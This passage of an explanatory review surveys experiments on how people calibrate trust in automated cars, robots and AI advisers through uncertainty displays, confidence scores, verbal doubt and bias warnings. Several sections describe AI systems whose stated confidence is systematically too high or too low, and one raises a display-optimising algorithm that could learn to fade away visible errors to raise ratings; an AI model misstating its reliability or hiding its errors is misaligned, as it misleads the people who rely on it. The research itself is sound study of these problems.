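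Eye tracking supports that explanation. In the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, people with the display looked at the road for 22 percentage points more of the time, and at the tablet for 22 points less, than in the previous 40 seconds. The other group did not significantly change where they looked. Trust fell as the fog thickened, but only among people with the display.

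The display also had drawbacks. People who had it reported more effort and completed fewer searches, even in clear conditions, because they kept checking it. Before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people who monitor such displays for a long time start to miss changes.

The main limitation is that each drive had only one failure, which came when the display showed the highest uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues chose a single failure because frequent ones would be unrealistic, but this made the heartbeat a better signal than most real robots have. If the car had failed in clear weather, the heartbeat would have given no warning. The experiment also cannot show whether drivers would still look up after ten foggy drives without a failure.

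A display also has to get drivers' attention. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compares four versions of a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. As a hazard developed, drivers in the baseline group and those who saw only an uncertainty display stayed focused on other activities. Drivers whose version included an interruption monitored the hazard more appropriately. At one point in the drive, those who got both the interruption and the uncertainty display reacted faster than those who got only the interruption.

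Signals that people can notice without looking at a dashboard may take less effort. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) summarizes later work by Kunze's team, in which a light strip and a vibrating seat left drivers more attention for the road.

### Showing what the car recognises and predicts

A heartbeat or a row of bars can show that the car is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. Colley, Eder and colleagues instead coloured in the objects that the car recognised, using software that assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". When the colours appear directly over the street, a passenger can notice a pedestrian who hasn't been coloured in. This addresses a problem with audits of detection software, which is that its own screen doesn't show the people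 it misses.

In the first of two online studies, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated ride with perfect recognition. They trusted the car more when the colours covered the street than when a tablet showed them. In the second, 41 people watched real city footage coloured by software that made mistakes, and the colours sometimes flickered. They felt more aware of the situation with the colours (21.0 against 16.6 on the questionnaire), but their average trust score was almost the same (3.32 against 3.31).

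One participant wrote that the colours revealed "how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the car too much without them. But on average, participants gave higher ratings to how well the car recognised things when they saw the colours. Participants didn't have to spot or respond to a pedestrian the car had missed, so the study can't show whether the display helped them judge the car more accurately.

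In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested lines on the road that showed where vehicles were predicted to go. The lines changed from blue where the prediction was certain to red where it was uncertain. In a simulation with 280 viewers, none of the 12 designs significantly changed trust, perceived safety or mental workload compared with having no lines.

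In another experiment, 238 people watched real footage showing the car's planned path, other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither. People trusted the car more when they could see its planned path (3.71 against 3.41 out of 5). The paper's abstract also says that seeing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer, but its results section reports no significant difference.

People who saw the predicted paths rated the car's braking and steering more highly than people who saw no lines. The average rating for steering was about 6 out of 7 with the lines and 5.1 without them. The display improved people's opinion of the driving even though the driving was the same in every version. A person had driven the car while the researchers recorded the footage, and the researchers calculated the lines afterwards.

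In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), people who disliked a display also judged the car's abilities to be worse. Someone might doubt a car that brakes well because the outlines on its display flicker, or trust one that brakes badly because they look smooth.

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people two eight-minute commutes a day for three days, with coloured objects and icons for what pedestrians were likely to do. Average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 out of 5, and people felt safer, although some had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections. Everyone saw the display, so the increase may have come from watching several rides end safely.

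Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to help design an automated vehicle's display in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, a three-day online study of 74 people. The algorithm adjusted 16 settings, such as whether to colour in objects and how transparent to make them, and used people's ratings to choose the next version. The goals included more trust, more perceived safety and less mental effort. People who continued this process over all three days gave better ratings on every goal.

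This is an efficient way to make a display people like, but none of the algorithm's goals is for passengers to judge the car accurately. If flickering colours lowered trust, the algorithm could learn to fade them or turn them off, which would hide the errors that passengers most need to see. The researchers also discuss shortcomings of optimising for subjective ratings.

### A confidence display for pedestrians

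Pedestrians can't see a car's dashboard, so Luo and colleagues put its confidence on the outside. Their 26 participants, aged 18 to 34, wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a two-lane street at night. A car with no driver approached from the right and began to brake 35 metres away. When it stopped, it projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. Each person experienced four versions:

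| Signal | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on the front of the car | "Pedestrian Detected" and 90%, with steady braking | "Pedestrian Detected" and 20%, with steady braking |
| Uneven braking | Slows from 11 to 4 metres per second, speeds up to 6, then stops | Slows from 11 to 2 metres per second, speeds up to 7, then stops |

People rated the screen as easier to notice and more intuitive than uneven braking. They also felt safer and trusted the car more with the screen, and 19 of the 26 preferred it. With both signals, people rated safety and trust higher when the car showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence. The car even seemed more confident, on average, when its screen showed 20% than when it braked unevenly.

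The uneven braking may explain much of this. The cars with screens braked steadily, while even the "confident" version without a screen sped up towards the pedestrian before stopping. People preferred a steady car with a number to an unsteady car without one, but no version combined steady braking with a blank screen, so the experiment doesn't show that the number itself made them feel safer.

Many people also misunderstood the signals, which nobody had explained to them. Seven took the percentage to mean confidence or certainty, and six took it to mean how accurately the car had detected them. Four thought it was the battery charge, and one at first took the screen for an advertisement. Seven people read the uneven braking as hesitation, but others thought the car had a fault, was confused or had changed its mind.

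A pedestrian who mistakes the 20% for battery charge gets no warning. The low-confidence version was also contradictory, because a confidence of 20% was a reason to wait, while the green crossing was a signal to walk. The number also stayed at 20% after the car had stopped, although a real car's confidence that it would yield should have risen by then.

In interviews, 12 people said the information about uncertainty made them feel safer and 10 said it made them feel less safe. One said they would feel safe crossing at 90% but would wait at 20%. If 90% were literally the chance that the car will stop, one car in ten would not stop, so nobody should step out in front of it. Both 90% and 20% are too low to cross safely, just as 90% and 70% were both too low to justify leaving the robot alone in the glassware example. Another participant more reasonably found even 95% insecure.

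The car stopped every time, so the study can't show whether people would avoid a car that was wrong. Participants did not know the car would always stop, and in a practice run one had driven past without slowing. But Luo and colleagues compared the versions using questionnaires and interviews, and did not compare when people stepped into the road. Even if they had compared this, waiting for the 20% car would have counted as underreliance, because that car always stopped. To test appropriate reliance, some virtual cars would need to fail to yield, and those showing low confidence would need to fail more often.

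### Drivers, passengers and pedestrians

The same confidence figure is worth different amounts to these three groups, because they have different options and different amounts of time.

| Person | What they can do | Time in the experiments | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who must take over on request | Look up, prepare, take control | At least 40 seconds of high uncertainty, then 7 seconds after the request | A warning that is hard to miss |
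| Passenger in a fully automated car | Usually nothing during the ride | The whole journey | Information before the trip |
| Pedestrian | Wait, step back or cross | About 6.5 seconds while the car brakes steadily | A clear sign that the car has stopped for them |

Drivers have the most to gain from seeing the car's confidence, because they can act on a gradual change before anything goes wrong. Passengers have plenty of time to study a detailed display but can do little with it. Jansen and colleagues assumed that their passengers couldn't intervene, and some asked for a way to. If passengers can't intervene, a sudden red line on the road might only frighten them. They could make better use of a warning before the trip, for example that the car recognises pedestrians less reliably in heavy rain, because they could still postpone the trip or travel another way.

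Pedestrians have little time and did not choose to deal with the car. One of Luo's participants said, "All I need to know is whether I can cross." Pedestrians can't tell that from a percentage. They may also have to read it at an angle when crossing at night, as some participants complained.

### When low confidence lowers trust

Several of these experiments found that people trusted a car less when it showed low confidence. Designers may see this as a drawback, since people who distrust a car may not use it, but whether it is one depends on how the car then performs. In the simulator of Kunze and colleagues, the car did fail in thick fog, so drivers were right to trust it less there. Those with the display were better prepared. In the virtual street, the car that showed 20% confidence stopped as reliably as the one that showed 90%, so the lower trust was a reasonable response to an inaccurate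 number.

Average trust scores can't distinguish these cases, and they also depend on the conditions researchers choose. Suppose drivers with a display give a car 70% trust in clear weather and 40% in fog, while drivers without one give it 60% throughout. If four fifths of the drive is clear, the display raises average trust to 64%. If four fifths is foggy, the display lowers it to 46%, even though drivers respond to the same display in the same way. Such differences in conditions might partly explain why the two 2013 studies disagree, though Jansen and colleagues suggest that Helldin's bars lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty.

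Even justified distrust can do harm if it leads a driver to take over from a car that still drives better in fog than they would. It would then be safer for the driver to watch the road with their hands near the wheel, and a display could show that instruction.

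## Experiments on reliance on uncertain AI advice

Few experiments with robots or automated cars measure separately how often people rely on the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers do this more often with AI advisers, programs that suggest an answer and leave the decision to a person. They can pick questions with known answers, make sure some of the advice is wrong, and record whether people follow it. Mistakes don't break anything, so one participant can make dozens of decisions in half an hour.

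### Relying less and choosing better

A message about uncertainty can make people follow less advice of every kind, or it can help them choose which advice to follow. Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and its user gives the opposite answer whenever they reject its advice. The figures are invented:

| Message | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
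|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 | 80 | 62 |
| Makes the user more cautious about everything | 42 | 18 | 60 | 54 |
| Helps the user choose | 54 | 6 | 60 | 78 |

Both messages reduce the total from 80 to 60, so a study that counted only the total would find no difference between them. The general warning makes the user reject 6 more wrong answers, but also 14 more right ones.

The effect of a general fall in reliance also depends on how accurate the program is. If only 30 of its 100 answers were right, following 60% of them instead of 80% would raise the number of correct decisions from 38 to 46. If half were right, the number would stay at 50. Several of the experiments below use an adviser that is wrong half the time, which gives researchers plenty of errors to study but makes the harm from needless caution hard to see.

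### Confidence scores that did not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone in a 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After making a prediction, participants chose between it and a model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

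People who saw the model's confidence scores were more selective about when to follow it. When its confidence was above 80%, they switched to its prediction more often than people who didn't see the scores. Without scores, people switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over the decision before seeing the model's prediction, which is closer to letting a robot start a task.

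However, final answers were no more accurate with the scores than without them. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model was right 75% of the time, and the model did better at every level of confidence. People could see from a low score that the model might be wrong, but their own answer was even less likely to be right. At high confidence, people and the model mostly agreed already, so switching to the model's answer more often made little difference.

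Zhang and colleagues also showed people how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. These explanations did not make people more selective about when to rely on the AI, though only nine people saw them.

### Expressing doubt in words

A program can also express doubt in a sentence. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people were given eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, four of which were right and four wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt. Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

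| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without doubt | 81% | 64% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" on half of its answers | 78% | 68% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" on half of its answers | 75% | 73% |

Only the first-person version differed significantly from the AI that expressed no doubt. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, a general fall in reliance would have left accuracy unchanged, so accuracy must have improved because people chose better when to rely on the AI. An exploratory analysis supports this, since people did better on the questions the AI got wrong and no worse on those it got right.

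The researchers added the doubtful wording at random to right and wrong answers, so people could not tell from it which answers were wrong. It seems to have prompted them to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a doubtful opening and 23% of the others. They still did no better than people without the AI, who used their own searches for 93% of their answers.

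The phrase "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but did not change how trustworthy they thought it was.

### Doubt about parts of an answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar test of whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. The 192 participants answered eight medical questions with advice from a language model that was again wrong half the time. They saw the model's uncertainty as a single score, a diagram with a score for each argument, or shading on individual words.

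| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% |

The shaded words increased people's agreement with the model's right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so people relied on the model more without choosing better. None of the displays significantly changed overall accuracy or the gap between how often people agreed with right answers and with wrong ones.

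The diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it opened the model's links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside sources, but the people who saw it did not answer more accurately. The diagram seems to have replaced checking, which the doubtful sentences in the study by Kim and colleagues had encouraged.

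The researchers kept the model's confident wrong answers, because current models often give them. Their results therefore show how people respond to typical uncertainty estimates, which may differ from how they would respond to good ones.

The best format may also depend on the case. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to match customers' emails with prepared replies. A program ranked eight replies and marked each with either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, its first choice was wrong and its second was right:

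| Scores of first and second choice | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Both yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The red light may have discouraged people from choosing a correct reply, while two yellow lights may have prompted them to compare the replies. The numbers made the first choice look better in both cases. This explanation is tentative because the emails differed in difficulty and every participant saw uncertainty in some form.

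### When stated confidence is wrong

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested advice from a program whose stated confidence was systematically too high or too low. The 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the program's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The program was right 70% of the time in all three groups.

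| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy after advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 |

An error of ten points in either direction removed more than a third of the benefit. Overconfidence led people to adopt more wrong suggestions, and underconfidence led them to reject more right ones. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident program and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one correctly described its confidence.

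In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during a practice phase whether the program was overconfident or underconfident, showed them after each photograph whether it had been right, and summarised its performance at the end. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated program now recognised the problem. They could in principle have corrected for it by adding ten points to the program's stated confidence or subtracting ten from it, but people with the overconfident program also lost trust in its suggestions, which were as accurate as before. They followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and their final accuracy did not improve.

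This resembles the general fall in the invented example. But the experiments were separate, and the help combined several kinds of information, so the comparison can't show which kind made people too cautious.

Longer practice with feedback can produce a more precise correction. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The cloud actually contained equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

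| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI were as accurate as those with the standard one. The overconfident AI's users accepted 62% of its wrong answers early on but only 19% later. By then they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had become more selective, not just more cautious.

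Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model that uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 1.39. A person converts the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its chance of being right:

log-odds of own estimate = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 80% as about 83%. After each answer, they adjust both:

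error = outcome − own estimate

new b = b + learning rate × error

new w = w + learning rate × error × log-odds of stated confidence

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the AI was wrong after stating 80% confidence, the error is about −0.83. With a learning rate of 0.1, b falls to 0.52 and w to 0.58, so the person will treat the next 80% as about 79%. The full model allows different learning rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers. It matched 75% of people's decisions.

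Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

The AI's confidence in this experiment was also an unusually strong signal of whether its answers were correct. Even when that confidence was too high or too low on average, an ideal observer could have used it to judge about 97% of answers correctly. That corresponds to an ROC-AUC above 0.99, while the failure detector in *SAFE* reached 0.64 on a real robot's unfamiliar tasks. People would probably need many more trials to learn from a signal as weak as the one in *SAFE*.

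*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a survey in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This is plausible if people were rejecting too much good advice, because any message that made them rely on the AI more would then help. With a worse adviser, such a message would do harm. The paper also describes an experiment in which confidence scores had little effect on trust. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed had a larger effect.

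### Guidance on what a system can do

People may understand an uncertainty figure and still not know whether they would do better themselves. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) therefore added guidance on what people and the AI system can each do. Uncertainty displays alone did not improve people's understanding of the AI or their joint performance with it, compared with recommendations alone. With the guidance added, people were significantly better at correctly relying on their own judgement, and joint performance improved somewhat.

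This fits the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants had little reason to trust their own judgment when the model's confidence was low. A robot might give such guidance by saying, "I often fail to grasp transparent objects, which most people can pick up easily." Schäfer and colleagues report a benefit from combining guidance with uncertainty displays, so guidance alone might help less.

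General warnings have had weaker effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment showed a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result. Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. The most complete one included a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment.

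Trust ratings differed slightly between people who received this warning and those who had seen no examples, and the differences depended on the measure. Showing people confident or unconfident examples made no clear difference. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how closely people's trust ratings for individual assessments matched the AI's performance, while the particular set of 15 lesions explained about 31%.

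Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than the information they receive in advance. But part of that difference comes from how calibration is calculated, by comparing trust with the AI's accuracy. Someone who always reports 70% trust is perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is 70% accurate and 20 points off on one where it is 50% accurate, even if they never noticed a change in accuracy. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the set of lesions explained only about 6% of the variation.

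Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is unsurprising, because participants never learned which assessments were right, whereas those in the dot experiment got feedback every time. The study measured ratings, not reliance.

Doctors may also pay more attention to the individual case than to general information about the AI. In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account* (Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues, 2026), trainee general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions with AI help. Telling them how well the AI performed did not affect how they changed their diagnoses or how accurate they were, although a favourable description raised their confidence more than an unfavourable one. They could still tell good advice from bad to some extent.

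### A partner that may pick the wrong object

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), an AI places puzzle pieces on a board according to a person's instructions. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to asking a household robot to move an object. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces, so they may ask for "the pink spiral" without knowing that two pieces fit that description.

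The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges. For each placement, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. The last column below shows how often participants responded correctly, either by accepting a right placement or by questioning a wrong one. It is calculated from the other two columns and the 36% figure.

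| What participants received | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The same, plus doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, plus doubt when the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% | 54% |
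| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. Describing the piece helped them choose which placements to accept without making them more cautious about right ones, and it required no estimate of uncertainty. A robot could say "I've picked up the tall glass with the blue rim." But the researchers knew which piece the AI had placed, whereas a robot that mistakes a vase for a jug would describe it wrongly.

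Warnings about uncertainty helped people almost as much as seeing the board when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. No real system could do this, because it wouldn't have the correct answers. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 warnings (69%) were on wrong placements, barely above the 64% expected by chance. People accepted the right placements that carried these warnings 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw only the description.

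These warnings might do more harm with a better AI. If 80% of placements were right and people accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would respond correctly 71% of the time with the description alone, but 58% of the time with added warnings based on the AI's own uncertainty.

Poelitz and colleagues also found why the AI's uncertainty was a poor guide. Three OpenAI models became more uncertain when instructions were vague. When the board contained several similar pieces, they made many more mistakes but became hardly any more uncertain. They often chose a lookalike with almost as much confidence as they chose the right piece. A robot with the same weakness would probably not warn anyone that it might take the wrong glass from a cupboard full of similar ones.

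Participants judged recordings, and their choices did not affect the puzzle. In live work, they could have asked a question and used the reply.

### Pooled evidence on trust

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experimental studies that compared messages that did and did not communicate uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies had individually found none. There was also no overall effect in the seven studies without major design flaws.

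This is fairly good evidence that admitting uncertainty does not generally destroy trust. It is much weaker evidence about reliance, which Kim and colleagues found can change while trust stays the same. Many of the studies also used invented situations. Some of the comparison messages expressed certainty, while others did not mention uncertainty.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed research on AI advice and found that researchers still use competing measures of reliance, which would make results on reliance harder to pool.

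### From advisers to robots

Some of these results probably apply to robots. People are likely to take a robot's confidence figures more or less literally at first, and to become less willing to accept its good work as well as its bad work after a badly placed warning. A robot that picks up the wrong glass also creates much the same problem as an AI that places the wrong puzzle piece.

A robot's owner may be better able to use a warning than participants in the income experiment were. Those participants had trouble with the same cases that were hard for the model, but most people can fold a towel or pick up a glass that is difficult for a robot to handle.

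Checking may be harder with a robot. People who doubted a medical answer could search the internet for as long as they liked, but someone who sees a robot arm moving towards a vase may have only a few seconds. The robot would therefore have to give its warning before it moves, or pause afterwards.

Following bad advice and rejecting good advice also differ in how much harm they do, but most adviser experiments score decisions by accuracy, which treats the two as equally harmful. In the invented table, the general warning prevented 6 errors but caused 14 needless rejections. It would still be worthwhile if each error did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a needless rejection, as a broken vase easily could.

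Owners would also learn more slowly than participants in the dot experiment, whose AI was wrong half the time, because a robot that succeeds at 95% of its tasks fails only two or three times in 50. And an owner who takes over whenever the robot's confidence is low never finds out whether it would have failed, so they could keep doing jobs that an underconfident robot would have done well.

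## Experiments on telling people about bias

An owner can learn that a robot is clumsy by watching it break things, but bias is harder to notice because someone has to compare how the robot treats different people. A warning might lead people to notice the bias, trust the robot less, correct the decisions it affected, or reach fairer results overall. Experiments often find one of these effects without the others.

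Very few of these experiments involve robots. The two described here were run by largely the same team, and neither warned people that the robot was biased. The evidence on warnings comes from experiments with software that gives advice.

### A robot that favours men or women

In *Implications of AI Bias in HRI* (Hitron, Morag and Erel, 2023), 66 students debated television regulation in pairs of one man and one woman. A simple robot that looked nothing like a person turned towards whoever should speak and, at the end, towards the winner. The researchers had scripted its movements but told the students that it had learned from debates moderated by humans. Each version of the robot moderated 11 debates.

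| Version of the robot | Man's speaking time | Woman's speaking time | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured the man | 120 seconds | 65 seconds | Man |
| No preference | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | Tie |
| Favoured the woman | 65 seconds | 120 seconds | Woman |

In interviews afterwards, 29 of the 44 students who had met a biased version described it as objective. One woman whom the robot had favoured said, "Time was evenly split between us throughout the debate." Only four students attributed the robot's behaviour to bias, and all four had met the version that favoured women. Another 18 attributed it to something about the speakers, such as a more confident voice. When the robot favoured the man, 17 of 22 students agreed that he had won.

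An earlier debate study, Hitron, Megidish and colleagues' *AI bias in Human-Robot Interaction*, had a similar result. Only one participant identified the robot's bias towards men.

Students who missed a difference of almost a minute clearly failed to notice unequal treatment. It is more understandable that students didn't identify the cause, because each saw only one debate. It would take many debates to show whether the robot favours men in general or preferred this man's arguments.

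The students then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, they pressed the same key for women's names and words about leadership, such as "ambitious". In the next, men's names shared the key with those words. People who associate leadership with men tend to be slower when women's names share the key. The students were 171 milliseconds slower with women's names than with men's after the robot that favoured men, and 73 milliseconds slower after the neutral one. After the robot that favoured women, they were 31 milliseconds faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

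Hitron and colleagues conclude that a biased robot can strengthen stereotypes and that one with the opposite bias can remove them. The evidence for this is weak because each version had only 22 participants, the differences from the neutral robot were close to the threshold for significance, and nobody took the test before the debate. The test measured reaction times immediately after the debate, not how the students later treated anyone. The study also didn't measure reliance, because the rules required students to speak when the robot turned to them.

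### Bias in training data

A maker could show people the data a system learned from, so that they can spot problems before using the system. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments on this, with 769 people and a system meant to recognise facial expressions. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, some participants saw training pictures in which the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, while others saw only white faces.

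Most participants did not notice any bias. They tended to notice it only when the system performed worse on Black people's faces. Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem in the data, particularly when all the unhappy faces were Black.

Waiting for a robot to show bias is a poor safeguard, because somebody has to experience the errors first. Makers also can't assume that affected users will always report the bias. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate biased image-search results. Participants from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate the results as severely harmful, but there was no similar pattern for marginalised racial groups.

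A written summary may work better than pictures. *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) cites earlier work by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of training data helped people identify biases. Chen and Sundar's own experiment tested information about label accuracy instead. Each of the 430 participants saw a sample of training pictures with either accurate labels, such as "happy" for happy faces, or mixed-up labels. Accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system, but not when people saw it perform worse for one race.

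That response is sensible, because accurate labels don't rule out bias. Every label can be correct in a training set where all the happy faces are white. Telling people that "99% of our training labels are correct" could therefore reassure them about a robot that works badly for them, at least until they see it fail.

Messages about diversity have a similar weakness. *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among the people who labelled it were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. Whether the extra trust is justified depends on the system's error rates for each group, and a diverse set of pictures doesn't guarantee that those rates are acceptable.

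### Following biased recommendations

People can also act on bias without noticing it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people who screened job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Two of the qualified applicants were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, and nobody told them it might be biased.

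The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager. Because participants had to choose three people, they nearly always had to favour one group.

| AI's recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Estimated chance that a participant favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
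| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| No White applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the preferences of a moderately biased AI almost exactly. They resisted extremely biased versions slightly, but still followed them about 90% of the time.

This result is harder to judge than ordinary overreliance because the applicants are equally qualified. Letting the AI break a tie isn't a mistake in any single case, and the unfairness appears only across many choices. A measure of appropriate reliance that counts how often people follow wrong advice would therefore miss it.

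A low opinion of the AI did not reliably protect people from its influence. When it recommended no White applicants for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its advice as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants than they were without advice. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that a warning would work just by lowering people's opinion of a system.

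Wilson and colleagues also gave some participants an implicit association test before the task, similar to an exercise in workplace bias training. These participants tended to choose applicants who went against stereotypes more often, by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People's scores on the test did not help predict their choices, which is another reason to be cautious about the test results in the debate study.

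### Warning people about a biased system

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested an explicit warning. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

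For some participants, the model used the applicant's gender directly, and they could see it. For others, it used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had influenced the prediction.

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below an 80% threshold in US anti-discrimination law. Some of those who saw universities also received a guide to which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

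When the model used gender directly, the warning alone did not significantly affect participants' decisions or how fair they thought the model was. The table shows the results when the model used universities. The last column compares the rates at which participants approved women and men.

| Information added | People thought the model less fair | Women's approval rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
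| Chart alone | No clear change | Fell |
| Warning alone | No clear change | No clear change |
| Warning and guide to universities | Yes | No clear change |
| Warning, for people who already had the chart | Yes | Rose |
| Warning and guide, for people who already had the chart | Yes | Rose |
| Chart, warning and guide, compared with none of them | Yes | No clear change |

The chart seems to have made biased predictions more persuasive. Some people who saw it wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The warning undid some of that harm, but people who received everything decided no more fairly than people who received nothing. No group did both rounds without a warning, so some of the improvement in the second round may have come from practice.

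Trust followed a different pattern from fairness. When the model used universities, the chart, warning and guide together lowered people's trust in it. When it used gender directly, the chart and the warning generally had no significant effect on trust. Some participants accepted the warning but still followed the model, including one who wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

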